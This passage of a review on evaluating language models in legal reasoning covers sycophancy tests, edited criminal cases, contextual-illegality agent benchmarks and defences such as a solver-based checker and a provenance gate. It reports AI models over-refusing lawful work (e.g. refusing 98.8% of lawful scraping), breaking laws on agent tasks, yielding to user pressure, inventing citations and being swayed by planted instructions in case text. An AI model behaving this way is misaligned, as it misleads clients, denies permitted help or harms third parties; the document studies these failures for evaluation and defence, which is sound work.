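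The benchmark's standard also benefits from hindsight. In the settlement case, the first court treated the agreement as voluntary, and only the appeal court revoked it. A lawyer advising the worker beforehand might reasonably have argued invalidity as well, provided the memo warned that this argument was weak. But in many of the US cases, the decision is a leading precedent that a competent lawyer today would know.

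Zhang and colleagues had legal experts check 422 of the panel's decisions on the questions asked and issues resolved. The experts agreed with 95.5% of them (kappa = 0.85). This supports those two scores, but the distinction between adopting a story and inventing support depends on Fact Resolution and Fidelity, which this check did not cover.

DLawBench ran each case with four styles of client: cooperative, dependent (deferring to the lawyer), withdrawn and adversarial (challenging the lawyer). Dependent and withdrawn clients hurt the models' performance much more than adversarial clients did. The result for adversarial clients doesn't contradict the collapse under plain disagreement, because the two tests measure different things. An adversarial client in DLawBench still volunteers information, and the model gives its conclusion only once, at the end. A withdrawn client gives the model fewer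 facts, so some of the loss comes from missing information rather than sycophancy.

### When the user is right to object

A model can be right to change its answer after an objection, because its first answer may be wrong. Similarly, a judge has to be open to persuasion to give the parties a fair hearing.

Even an objection without reasons can be evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 65 of 100 legal questions right, and users object to 13 of the right answers and 28 of the 35 wrong ones. More than two-thirds of the objections are then justified, so the model has good reason to check its work. But if the users are clients who object whenever an answer goes against them, an objection may be no evidence that the answer is wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Atwell and colleagues, who use a Bayesian framework (a formal account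 of how evidence should change beliefs) to argue that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy.

A legal answer also needs legal grounds. The café owner's objection is a reason to reread the clause and the dates, but if they still show that the notice was late, her disagreement is not a legal ground for the opposite answer.

Researchers call a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive, and the reverse progressive. Yang and colleagues count only regressive changes as failures, because a progressive change is "not clearly an error". In a SycEval-style test on mathematical and medical questions, three small open models had regressive change rates of 42.6%, 45.7% and 67.9%. SycEval counts both kinds of change in its overall rate, and *FIGS* criticises this for giving the same label to giving in to pressure and making a justified correction.

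Counting the directions separately can completely change the assessment. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a user objects to every answer. Both models change 30 answers:

| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 54 |
| Model D | 6 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 78 |

C and D have identical flip rates. But C changes 30% of its answers whether they are right or wrong, and any change to a wrong answer on a yes-or-no question makes it right, so its 12 corrections are no sign of judgement. D changes mostly wrong answers. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha calls this ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones "correction selectivity". A test that challenges only right answers cannot measure it, and would give a perfect score to a model that never changes an answer.

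*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a design that also detects stubbornness. Its benchmark, CoPE-Bench, starts with questions the model answers correctly and then adds pressure, new information or both. When it adds both, the original answer, the answer the user wants and the answer the new information supports all differ. To apply this to the bicycle case, suppose the model has answered "theft" because the bicycle was worth 1,400 euros and petty taking applies below 1,000.

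| User's next message | Correct answer | Surrender | Stubbornness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You're wrong. This is no offence." | Theft | No offence | Not applicable |
| "The valuer has corrected the value to 600 euros." | Petty taking | Not applicable | Theft |
| "The valuer has corrected the value to 600 euros, so this is no offence." | Petty taking | No offence | Theft |

The third message is the most informative because each possible answer has a different meaning. If there were only two possible answers, a model that gave in to the user could appear to have used the new value. CoPE-Bench deliberately uses new information that contradicts what the model has learned, so a model that keeps its original answer may distrust the information. A legal tester can avoid this by changing a fact in the invented case, which the model knows nothing about beforehand, and stating that both sides accept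 the new fact.

The tester also needs a control without the objection, and should read each reply as well as score it. A model may keep the right verdict but praise the café owner's weak argument or examine the seller's case more harshly than the owner's. *FIGS* points out that SycEval misses such failures. Long reasoning does not guarantee a correct answer either, since Huang and Zhang found in arithmetic that a planted derivation can help a model hold on to its answer whether that answer is right or wrong.

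Finally, some objections should contain a sound legal reason. Suppose the contract also says that an emailed notice takes effect when sent, and the owner sent hers on 15 June, but a fault delayed its arrival until 20 June. If the model overlooked that clause and she points it out, it should change its answer and say that the cancellation was valid. In a matching version, she could point just as confidently to an irrelevant clause on late payment, and the model should keep its original answer.

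## Changing facts that should change the answer

The tests in this group change a material fact and check whether the model gives the new correct answer. They are needed because a model that never changed its answer would pass every test of wording, irrelevant detail, opinion and pressure, but would be useless to a client whose facts had changed.

### Two models, two kinds of edit

Suppose a tester has 100 cases about stolen goods, and the correct answer to each is either theft or petty taking. Each case has two edited versions, one that paraphrases it and one that moves the value of the goods across the 1,000-euro threshold. Models E and F both get 80 of the originals right. Model E then repeats its original answer for both edited versions, while Model F works out each version separately and makes some mistakes.

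| Out of 100 cases | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 80 | 80 |
| Same answer after the paraphrase | 100 | 88 |
| Right after the paraphrase | 80 | 72 |
| Right after the new value | 20 | 74 |
| Right on the original and after the new value | 0 | 70 |

A red team that used only paraphrases would rank Model E first, even though its answers do not depend on the fact that decides the case. Model E got 20 answers right after that fact was changed only because its original answers were wrong and the change happened to make them correct.

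Testing only material changes would be just as misleading. A model that switched its answer after every edit would score 80 in the last row and beat Model F, but it would also switch after every paraphrase. Baral acknowledges the same problem with the edits in *LexFlip*. An edit that changes the meaning isolates the effect of meaning only if the tester also tries a paraphrase that preserves it, which Baral had not yet done.

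### Edited criminal cases

Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs of short Chinese criminal cases for this purpose. Each pair starts from a template for a type of crime, such as bribery, drug dealing or a traffic accident. One or more rules then edit the facts, for example by adding the defendant's surrender, changing an amount, or turning someone who knew about the crime into someone who took part unknowingly. Each record lists the statutes that apply to each suspect before and after the edit.

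The correct answers therefore come from the templates and the edit rules. The paper doesn't describe any review of these answers by lawyers, whereas law students and a professor checked the pairs in CAIL-MC. The cases are also short and simple, so a changed fact is much easier to notice than it would be in a client's file. They average 135 Chinese characters and 1.65 applicable statutes, compared with 889 characters and 4.53 statutes in one of the paper's collections of real judgments.

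GPT-5.2 scored 0.743 for change alignment and 0.691 for statute correctness without the solver-based system that the paper proposes. The statute score means it failed to name exactly the right statutes in about 31% of cases.

Some of those misses may have nothing to do with the edit. If the model overlooked an article that applied both before and after the edit, its answer is wrong, but it may still have used the new fact. To measure failures to update, a tester should take the cases that the model got right before the edit and count the answers that stayed the same separately from those that changed to something wrong.

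The average also depends on which facts the researchers edited. In the 296 pairs with a breakdown by category, the correct answer changed in about 176. Nine of these involved edits to the amount, and seven involved edits to mental state or role. If the whole set has a similar mix, GPT-5.2 could give the same answer for intent and negligence almost every time and lose only a few points on the average.

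### Choosing between similar statutes

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues grouped similar provisions into clusters, such as the articles on bribery or on contract and financial fraud. The model received a case and a cluster and had to name the articles that applied or say that none did. When at least one applied, GPT-5.2 named exactly the right ones in 58.6% of cases. It left out an applicable article in 39.4% and chose a similar but inapplicable one in 6.4%.

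The rates of these two errors add up to more than the 41.4% of cases the model got wrong, so both must have occurred together in about 4.4% of cases. In the remaining 35% with an omission, the model left out an article without substituting a wrong one. The test was designed to make the model confuse neighbouring offences, but this error was fairly rare.

The answer format probably explains part of the difference from the tests by Hu and colleagues, whose models had to choose one of four charges. An unsure model can't leave the answer blank there, so its uncertainty appears as a wrong charge. With an open list, it can leave out an article instead. A lawyer who checks every article in the answer will catch a wrong one but may easily overlook an omission.

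### Taking the evidence away

A tester can also change the correct answer by removing facts. In *PROSE*, Wang and colleagues supplement their pairs with 270 cases from two other Chinese collections, LeCaRD and Criminal-S, and present each case in four versions. The first has the full facts, the second is shorter but still supports the charge, the third omits a decisive fact, and the fourth contains only the accusation. The model should accept the charge in the first two versions and reject it in the other two. The second version is a useful control because a model that treats every short description as weak evidence will get it wrong.

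The researchers tested small models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Before any attempt to correct them, these models accepted most of the unsupported charges:

| Model and cases | Unsupported charges accepted | Supported charges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, LeCaRD | 85.0% | 3.57% |
| Qwen3-8B, Criminal-S | 63.0% | 3.25% |
| GLM-4-9B, Criminal-S | 84.25% | 0.25% |

GLM comes close to Model E. On a test of only well-supported charges, it would have been right 99.75% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but accuracy on ordinary convictions would not show whether they do. The labels cover only whether the text supports the charge, not whether a witness is credible or whether the evidence would meet a court's standard of proof.

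Wang and colleagues also trained both models on the matched pairs. Qwen then scored 98.9 out of 100 on new pairs of the same kind, under a measure that gives both verdicts equal weight. But it accepted 96.5% of the unsupported charges in the Criminal-S cases, up from 63.0% before training. GLM's rate rose from 84.25% to 97.25%.

The training may have taught the models to recognise how the researchers wrote the edited versions rather than what makes a charge fail. Baral warns of the same risk with his edits, since a developer could tune a system to a few templates without making it more sensitive to legal meaning in general. A very high score on minimal edits is therefore convincing only if the model also does well on cases that someone else built in a different way.

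### Routine acts that become unlawful

The same idea applies when a model carries out a task instead of giving a verdict. A supplier may normally email a café about an unpaid invoice. In the United States, once the café has filed for bankruptcy, the law generally bars creditors from trying to collect such debts. The request to write the email can be identical in both cases, so a model that checks only for suspicious wording will treat them the same.

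*Evaluating Contextual Illegality*, an ICML 2026 paper, tests models on four corporate-law scenarios of this kind. Circumstances such as a pending investigation or a bankruptcy filing make it unlawful to edit documents, trade stock, request payment or approve communications. The researchers tested the models in a chat and as agents, which can take actions with software tools, and compared the results with a human baseline.

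The best models consistently carried out the lawful requests and refused the unlawful ones. Results varied substantially between models and between scenarios, and one of the failures was refusing lawful requests too often. Reasoning models did better, as did models working as agents. Agents may have done better because they had to open the files containing the decisive fact, but the comparison alone cannot establish this. Four scenarios are a narrow basis for predicting how a model will handle other areas of law.

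In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt looked at one fact, whether a website prohibits scraping (the automated copying of its content). They instructed agents to scrape 1,626 popular sites that prohibit it and 269 that don't. Most agents obeyed the prohibition less than 5% of the time. On the sites without one, where scraping was lawful, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 98.8% of the time.

These opposite errors may have the same cause, since an agent that scrapes nearly every site and one that refuses nearly every site both act as if the prohibition made no difference. Claude refused 98.8% of lawful requests, so even perfect compliance on prohibited ones would be poor evidence that it could tell the two apart. Ignorance of the prohibition doesn't explain the low compliance, which persisted when agents had checked a site's terms and its robots.txt file, where the owner states what automated programs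 may visit. The 180 people in the human baseline complied about as often as the agents and refused lawful scraping much more often, so their results are not a standard for correct behaviour.

Rules on personal data raise the same issue. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes LARA, a test platform launched in May 2026 for the EU's data protection regulation and AI Act. Agents in a simulated business can send emails, make phone calls and manage customer records. They receive instructions that would ordinarily be acceptable but that require them to break the law in context. The report concludes that instructions, statutes and the provider's own policy all fail to bind the agents' behaviour. A panel of AI judges decides only whether the agent took a prohibited action, so an agent that did nothing would pass. Running each scenario again without the circumstance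 that makes the act unlawful would show whether the agent also does nothing when the act is lawful.

### New circumstances that leave the law as it was

Some added facts look material but aren't. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) asked 18 models to choose 25 job-interview questions from a list of 200. The researchers classified 50 of the questions as unlawful under US federal employment law, including "What are your childcare arrangements?" The other 150 are lawful, so a model could always complete the task without breaking the law.

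When the prompt contained only details of the job, unlawful questions made up at most 6.6% of any model's choices. The researchers then added a memo. In one version, an internal policy made certain personal topics mandatory, and in another, the company's insurer demanded that candidates have no pre-existing conditions. With the memo, the worst models chose unlawful questions more than 40% of the time. Picking at random would have produced 25%, so these models were following the memo.

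An employer's policy or an insurer's demand cannot make such a question lawful, so the correct choice stays the same. The newer OpenAI models did much better on this. With the insurer's memo, the share of unlawful questions was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Human-resources professionals also complied less with the law under pressure, but several models still did substantially worse.

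Nine US attorneys audited the list. Three of them judged each question labeled unlawful, and all three agreed with the label for 32 of the 50. Most of their disagreements were about whether asking the question is itself a violation or only evidence of intent to discriminate. A few percentage points of violations may therefore be open to dispute, but not an increase from 6% to 40%. A more serious weakness is that Nghiem and colleagues count a refusal as zero unlawful questions, so a model that refused to help with any interview would get a perfect score, as Model E does on paraphrases.

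*Blind Refusal* (2026) measures the opposite error, in requests for help getting around a rule. In some of its cases, the rule is unjust, comes from a body without the authority to impose it, or has a justified exception. Models gave usable advice in 24.6% of these cases and in 4.2% of the control cases, so the circumstances affected their answers, but not by much. Danger explains only part of the reluctance, because the models still withheld help 59.6% of the time in cases that required no independently dangerous knowledge.

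These figures don't measure how often the models got the law wrong, because an unjust rule can still be binding and a lawyer might properly decline to help someone evade it. Whether a body had the authority to make a rule is more often a legal question than whether the rule is just, and the models helped most in the cases about authority.

### Minimal edits in other areas of law

A tester can build similar pairs wherever a clear rule depends on one fact. The rules in this table are invented, so a model cannot answer from memory:

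| Rule | Original case | Edit that changes the answer | Similar edit that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A business must register for tax if its yearly sales exceed 50,000 euros. | Sales are 48,000 euros, so it need not register. | Sales are 52,000 euros. | Sales are 44,000 euros. |
| A claim expires three years after the damage. | The damage occurred on 1 May 2021 and the claim came on 20 April 2024, in time. | The claim came on 20 May 2024. | The claim came on 20 March 2024. |
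| A shop may email advertising only to customers who consent. | The customer had consented, so the email was lawful. | She withdrew her consent the day before the email. | She withdrew her consent the day after the email. |
| For tenants who leave on or after 1 July, a landlord has 14 days instead of 30 to return the deposit. | The tenant left on 20 June and got the money on 10 July, in time. | The tenant left on 5 July and got the money on 25 July. | The tenant left on 25 June and got the money on 15 July. |

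The last column detects models that react to any new number or date. In the deposit example, the landlord takes 20 days in every version, so the model has to work out which statute applies and cannot rely on the length of the delay. At least one existing benchmark, *LawShift* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, tests how well models predict judgments after a statute is amended.

These pairs are easier to label than most edits to criminal cases, but a failure can still have several causes. If a model gets the limitation case wrong, it may have ignored the new date or miscounted the years. Asking the model separately how much time passed between the two dates would help distinguish these errors.

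### Does resistance to pressure cost responsiveness?

A model could resist misleading additions by giving little weight to anything beyond its first reading of the case. Some earlier results fit this explanation. Farui lost the least when given a wrong provision but also gained the least when given the correct one, and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern with leading questions. However, both models already had relevant knowledge, and a model that can answer correctly without help has less to gain from it.

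The clearest trade-off comes from an attempt to make models less ready to convict. Wang and colleagues tested OBJECTION, a method in which a second AI agent plays a defence lawyer and challenges the assumption of guilt at each stage of the reasoning. On the Criminal-S cases, both kinds of error changed sharply:

| Model | Unsupported charges accepted | Supported charges rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 63.0% | 3.25% |
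| Qwen3-8B with OBJECTION | 20.5% | 32.75% |
| GLM-4-9B alone | 84.25% | 0.25% |
| GLM-4-9B with OBJECTION | 17.0% | 44.25% |

Overall accuracy rose from about 67% to 73% for Qwen and from 58% to 69% for GLM. But a general reluctance to convict could also have raised accuracy, because both models had started out far too willing to accept a charge. The change clearly helps defendants whom the facts don't incriminate, but it is less satisfactory as legal reasoning, since GLM now rejected almost half of the charges that the facts supported.

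Chen and colleagues measured both stability and responsiveness in GPT-5.2, but on different cases. When they appended planted instructions or invented authorities to real judgments, the model's invariance was 0.057, so about 94% of its answers changed. Together with its much higher alignment score, this suggests that the model responds to almost any change.

The invariance figure is hard to interpret, though. The real judgments have about five applicable statutes each, and adding or dropping one counts as a change. The attack overturned 56.25% of the answers that had been exactly right, and only 0.82% of all answers were right both before and after it. Under the paper's definitions, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 got the whole list right in only about 2% of cases before the attack. Lists this unreliable might often change on a rerun without any attack.

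Other results suggest that a model can respond to relevant changes and still ignore irrelevant ones. The best models in *Evaluating Contextual Illegality* did both. Most models in *The Paradox of Robustness* also did both, resisting emotional stories but following a reversed rule. GPT-4o did the same in the single appeal that Posner and Saran used. Chen and colleagues' solver-based system also scored higher than GPT-5.2 alone on both alignment and invariance.

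CoPE-Bench comes closest to testing the trade-off directly, because it can put pressure and new information in the same message. A legal test of this kind would need four versions of each case: the original, one with slanted wording, one with a changed material fact, and one with both. In the bicycle case, the fourth version might reduce the value to 600 euros and call the taking "a brazen theft". A model could handle the wording and the new value correctly when each appears alone but still answer "theft" when they appear together.

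## Reducing the failures: prompts, formal checks and control of sources

A good remedy makes a model ignore immaterial changes but not material ones. The simplest remedies change only the prompt. Others add software that checks the legal conclusion, control which texts can influence the answer, or check the citations afterwards.

### Better prompts

Hu and colleagues tested three prompt remedies on four of their models against the edit that adds the elements of a similar crime to the facts. The remedies were to insert the provision closest to the facts, to tell the model to reason step by step through the four elements of a crime, or to add two typical cases as worked examples, one of the crime in question and one of a similar crime. The table gives the performance drop ratio, the relative fall in accuracy after the edit. In each cell, the first figure is for elements taken from case facts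 and the second for elements taken from a provision.

| Model | No remedy | Retrieved provision | Step-by-step reasoning | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | 12.4% / 31.3% | 3.8% / 15.8% | 12.6% / 33.4% | 0.9% / 3.2% |
| ChatGLM3 | 5.2% / 12.3% | 6.1% / 5.4% | 5.7% / 10.7% | 0.0% / 6.2% |
| Llama 3 | 17.5% / 36.7% | 5.9% / 12.6% | 17.2% / 33.7% | 13.9% / 33.1% |
| Farui | 5.0% / 12.1% | 4.8% / 11.5% | 6.4% / 15.1% | 16.3% / 27.3% |

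The retrieved provision reduced the drop in seven of the eight comparisons. It may have done so by pointing to the correct option, since a correct provision had also raised accuracy when there was no adversarial pressure.

Step-by-step reasoning made the drop larger in five comparisons, though never by more than about three points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models do not understand the four elements. But the step-by-step prompt requires the model to work through the elements, including those the edit added, so a model that followed it carefully could well give the additions more weight.

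The worked examples helped three models but more than doubled the drop for Farui, the legal model, so the paper's conclusion that examples do not improve robustness fits only one of the four models. The benefit may not carry over to practice. If one example always came from the correct charge, the examples narrowed four options to two, and a user who doesn't know the correct charge could not choose such examples. The drop ratios also don't show how accurate each model was with the examples.

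Chen and colleagues tested similar prompts on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, against attacks that used planted instructions and invented authorities. One prompt told the model to match the facts to each element, rule out similar provisions and separate the facts of the case from any instructions in the text. The attack success rate fell only from 0.563 to 0.542, and worked examples brought it to 0.536.

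### LexGuard: checking the law with a solver

Chen and colleagues propose a system called LexGuard, in which the language model no longer decides which law applies. Language models first translate statutes and judicial interpretations into logical conditions of this form:

ArticleGuard ∧ ClauseGuard ⇒ Penalty

If a case falls within the general scope of an article and meets the conditions of one of its clauses, that clause's range of penalties applies. Before using the rules, the researchers check that the rules are well formed, that they do not contradict one another, and that known cases trigger the expected provisions.

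Two language-model agents then read the case, one for the prosecution and one for the defence. Each lists facts and proposes statutes. Another prompt turns the facts into fixed fields, such as the quantity of a drug. The system passes these fields to Z3, a solver that checks whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true together. LexGuard discards every proposed provision whose conditions fail. If the agents' facts conflict, the solver identifies the conflict and the system goes back to the case text.

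In the paper's main example, a man sold 2 grams of methamphetamine for 1,000 yuan. Article 347 of the Chinese Criminal Law covers drug trafficking, and the solver tries its encoded clauses from the most severe to the least:

| Condition | Penalty | Result for 2 grams |
|---|---|---|
| A large quantity, or a severe circumstance such as armed protection | 15 years, life or death | Fails |
| 10 to 50 grams of methamphetamine | At least 7 years | Fails |
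| A smaller quantity with a serious circumstance | 3 to 7 years | Fails |
| A smaller quantity without one | Up to 3 years | Holds |

If a tester raised the quantity to 12 grams, the second clause would apply and the minimum would become seven years. A retired judge's view that the sale was trivial would have no effect at this stage, because the encoded article has no field for opinions. Chen and colleagues also keep gender, wealth and other legally irrelevant attributes out of the conditions, so two cases that differ only in those attributes must get the same result if the language models extract the same facts from both.

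That proviso is important because having two opposing agents gives no protection when both make the same mistake. This happened with the drug seller whose administrative detentions were treated as previous convictions. The case text says that the police arrested him and that he confessed, but both agents wrote that he had given himself up, and the solver accepted voluntary surrender as a ground for a lighter sentence.

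Two of the published prompts make such errors more likely. One tells the defence agent that selects statutes to support the prosecution, which looks like a slip. The other, used to fill in the fields, tells the model to choose the most reasonable default when information is missing. So if a client never mentions the decisive date or amount, the solver may receive an invented value and be unable to detect that it was invented.

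### What each part contributes, and at what cost

The researchers removed one component at a time and measured how well the system named the applicable articles in a collection of real judgments. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of named articles that apply with the share of applicable articles that the system named. Specific provisions define crimes, while general provisions cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending.

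| Version | F1, general provisions | F1, specific provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Full LexGuard | 39.3 | 79.0 |
| Without the attorney agent | 37.9 | 69.6 |
| Without the debate over similar statutes | 29.1 | 67.5 |
| Without Z3 | 25.6 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 30.7 | 69.9 |

Without the Z3 solver, the system did worse than GPT-5.2 alone, so the other components did not improve on GPT-5.2 by themselves. Chen and colleagues credit the solver with filtering out inapplicable articles, but that doesn't explain why the system named 56% of the applicable specific provisions without the solver and 77% with it. Removing a filter should not make the system name fewer. The reduced version may also have lost the step that sends conflicting facts back for correction.

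The attorney agent raised the score for specific provisions by more than nine points, which is some evidence for putting both sides of a case to a model. However, this test measured accuracy on ordinary judgments, so we can't infer that a second advocate would offset a slanted account. The size of LexGuard's overall advantage is also uncertain, because GPT-5.2 alone scored 75.5 on specific provisions in the paper's main comparison on the same collection. Using that score would reduce LexGuard's lead from nine points to three and a half.

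An average case takes about ten calls to the language model and 107 seconds, and costs 8 US cents. The price is low for a legal opinion, but the wait is long for a chat. Someone also has to encode the statutes and update the encoding whenever the law changes.

After material changes, LexGuard scored 0.835 for change alignment and 0.770 for statute correctness, compared with 0.743 and 0.691 for GPT-5.2 alone. Its score for specific provisions was 81% after changes to the defendant's conduct, but only 51% after changes to mental state or role. These averages exclude 35 of the 296 pairs, for which the system returned no usable result.

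When choosing between similar statutes, LexGuard named exactly the right ones in 88.7% of cases, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.2. Its errors were concentrated in a few groups of provisions. It missed the applicable article in all four test cases on smuggling, all four on safety accidents and all four on drug storage. A faulty encoding would produce this pattern, because the solver would repeat the error in every case, but the agents may also have failed to propose the right article.

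### Many attacks still succeed

Immaterial changes in the form of planted instructions and invented authorities still misled LexGuard often:

| Measure | LexGuard | GPT-5.2 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 0.499 | 0.563 |
| Invariance | 0.260 | 0.057 |
| Right both before and after the attack | 0.157 | 0.008 |
| F1 under attack | 0.559 | 0.401 |

The attacks changed about three-quarters of LexGuard's answers and overturned half of its correct ones. The solver protects the encoded rules, but the agents read the attacker's text together with the facts, so that text can still affect which facts and statutes they propose.

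The two attack success rates are hard to compare because each covers only the cases that the system initially got right. The published figures imply that LexGuard initially got about 31% of cases right and GPT-5.2 about 2%.

Invariance looks especially low because the test compares whole lists of statutes. In the drug case, the list was Articles 64, 65, 67 and 347. If an attack led the system to drop only Article 64, which concerns confiscation, the answer would count as changed even though the offence and the sentencing range stayed the same.

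If each of about five articles independently had the same chance of staying in the answer, an invariance of 0.260 would correspond to a 76% chance per article, and 0.057 to a 56% chance. The real rates will differ, because an attack can also add articles and errors tend to occur together. But the calculation shows that a modest difference per article can produce a more than fourfold difference in invariance. Scoring the main offence separately would show how often an attack changed the charge itself.

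The results by type of attack don't match the overall figures. In that breakdown, LexGuard had the right list before the attack in only 5% to 11% of cases, while the totals imply 31%. Each success rate in the breakdown is also based on two to four correct answers, too few to tell which type of attack works best.

### The Provenance Gate

Another approach is to control which texts can affect the answer. Wang and colleagues, who define manipulation by its source, built a defence called the Provenance Gate. It reruns the question through the model without outside comments, regardless of their content.

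Suppose the record in the bicycle case gives a value of 1,400 euros and the model answers "theft". An authorised valuer then corrects the value to 600 euros, while an anonymous commenter argues that the law means the price of a new bicycle. With both entries in the prompt, the model still answers "theft". The gate removes the comment, queries the model again with only the valuer's correction added, and gets "petty taking". It returns that answer and reports that the comment had changed the result. A gate that repeated the query only when the decision changed would need fewer queries, but it would have missed this error because the answer was "theft" both before and after the two entries were added.

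When the gate queries the model again, it also prompts it to check whether any authorised entry changes or reinterprets the rule instead of adding a fact. The gate passes the case to a person if the decision has changed and the model has not excluded such a change or reinterpretation of the rule. It also does so if the model's answer lies exactly on the boundary between two decisions.

Wang and colleagues prove that the gate's output depends only on the question, the record and the authorised entries. This holds because none of the queries that determine the output contain the unauthorised text. The proof assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input and that the application labels every text with its true source. An attacker who slips unlabelled text into the record or takes over an authorised source can therefore still change the result. The proof also does not cover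 accuracy. If the model misreads the trusted material, the gate returns that mistake.

The gate stopped all 75 attacks that had succeeded against Jev, a commercial decision model, and all 225 that had succeeded against five other models. We would expect this from its design, because when there are no authorised entries, it returns the decision made before the comments. By comparison, prompts that told Jev to disregard the comments, marked them as outside text or repeated the task after them stopped only 41% to 57% of the attacks. When the attacker could adapt to them, these prompts reduced the number of successful attacks by only 24% to 38%.

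The researchers also built 18 records, each with one authorised change of fact, to test whether the gate blocked changes it should allow. On Jev, the gate accepted every authorised change. On the smallest model, it held back 45.5% of them because the model wrongly classed them as changes to the rule. None of these tests used legal cases.

### An opponent's argument as a proper input

The gate excludes outside comments, but a court must consider an opponent's argument. Suppose again that the café's emailed notice took effect when sent, so the cancellation is valid, and that the café's lawyer points out the clause the model overlooked. If the developer has labelled the lawyer as an unauthorised source, the gate will stop the model from correcting its answer.

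Labelling counsel as authorised creates a different problem, because the proof then excludes everything counsel writes, including slanted wording. The gate's extra question may also send the case to a person, since counsel's point concerns how to read the contract. That is sensible, but the gate would then leave many disputes about the law to human review.

Neither label fits a whole brief, which can contain evidence, legal authorities and persuasion on the same page. The facts are also often in dispute, and no source has the authority to settle them until the court decides between the parties' accounts.

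A law office could still use the gate's comparison as a warning. It would ask the model the question with and without the opponent's brief, and if the answers differed, a lawyer would look for the reason. The brief may have supplied an admitted fact or a provision that the model had missed, or only more persuasive wording. A court would have to test both parties' briefs this way, because removing only one side's brief would favour the other. Most chat models' answers also vary between runs, so each version of the question needs several runs.

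### Checking citations

Lawyers can check citations against sources outside the model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how much of this checking AI systems can do. They took 1,000 excerpts from US federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and inserted errors into half of them. They also added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. The errors included invented cases, case names that did not match the reference, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of a decision.

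Some systems worked as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions run by a non-profit organisation.

| System | Errors found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, as an agent | 62.8% | 76.1% |

With GPT-5, a lawyer would find more of the errors but would also have to investigate many more false alarms. The agent found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the false accounts, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

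A failed search does not prove that a case is invented. CourtListener lookups missed 132 genuine citations in the test set. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. CourtListener also does not show whether a precedent is still good law.

These checks are still necessary with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts. Early versions of GPT-4o invented or mismatched 1.2% of their citations, while the later GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.6%.

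*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested whether models detect misgrounding, and gave each model the cited text so that it did not have to find it. Fourteen model set-ups caught 93% to 100% of the errors when the citation pointed to an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In a small check, legal analysts disagreed with 12% to 16% of the test's labels, so some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim.

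In one example, a brief quoted a court as holding that statements "must be analyzed in context", but the cited page discussed competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and attributed to the page a sentence that was not there. It did something similar in about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. In 92% of the errors it missed in citations with direct quotations, the quoted words were not on the cited page, which an ordinary text search would have revealed.

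Verma then wrote a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page merely because it covered the right topic. The results for two models on legal briefs differ considerably:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, before and after | Correct citations flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% |

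Verma concludes that the prompt made models more suspicious in general instead of more discerning. That describes Gemini well, but with the prompt, Claude's error detection rate rose by 23 points while its false alarm rate rose by less than 2.

At these rates, if a brief had 50 citations and two pointed to the wrong page, Claude would flag about five citations and Gemini about 19. Each would catch one or both of the errors. A lawyer who read only the flagged pages would save far more time with Claude but would be more likely to miss an error.

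### What a law office or court can check

Suppose a law office receives an AI-written memo advising the café that its cancellation was invalid. The lawyer should first compare the facts in the memo with the documents, because a formally valid conclusion can rest on an invented surrender or a wrong date. If the file doesn't show when the notice arrived, the lawyer needs to ask the client.

Next, the lawyer should make a separate list of the provisions that might apply. Checking only the provisions in the memo would miss any that it left out, and such omissions were GPT-5.2's most common error with similar statutes.

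For each citation, the lawyer should confirm that the case exists, search the text for any quotation, and read the cited page. The words "expressly states" in a model's answer are not evidence that the page contains the statement. Finding out whether the case is still good law also requires a service that tracks later decisions.

The other side's citations need the same checks. Verma points to *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), in which one side filed invented citations. A California appeal court declined to make that side pay its opponents, because they had not alerted the court to the invented citations.

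The lawyer can then ask the model the question again in new conversations, with neutral wording and without the client's opinion or the seller's letter. If the answers vary when the prompt stays the same, a single answer is a poor basis for advice. If they change only when the seller's letter is included, the lawyer should check whether the letter makes a sound legal point.

Changing the decisive fact also helps. If the notice had arrived on 15 June instead of 20 June, the cancellation would have been valid, and a model that still calls it invalid has not applied the 14-day limit. A model can pass both tests and still be wrong, so the lawyer still has to read the clause and count the days.
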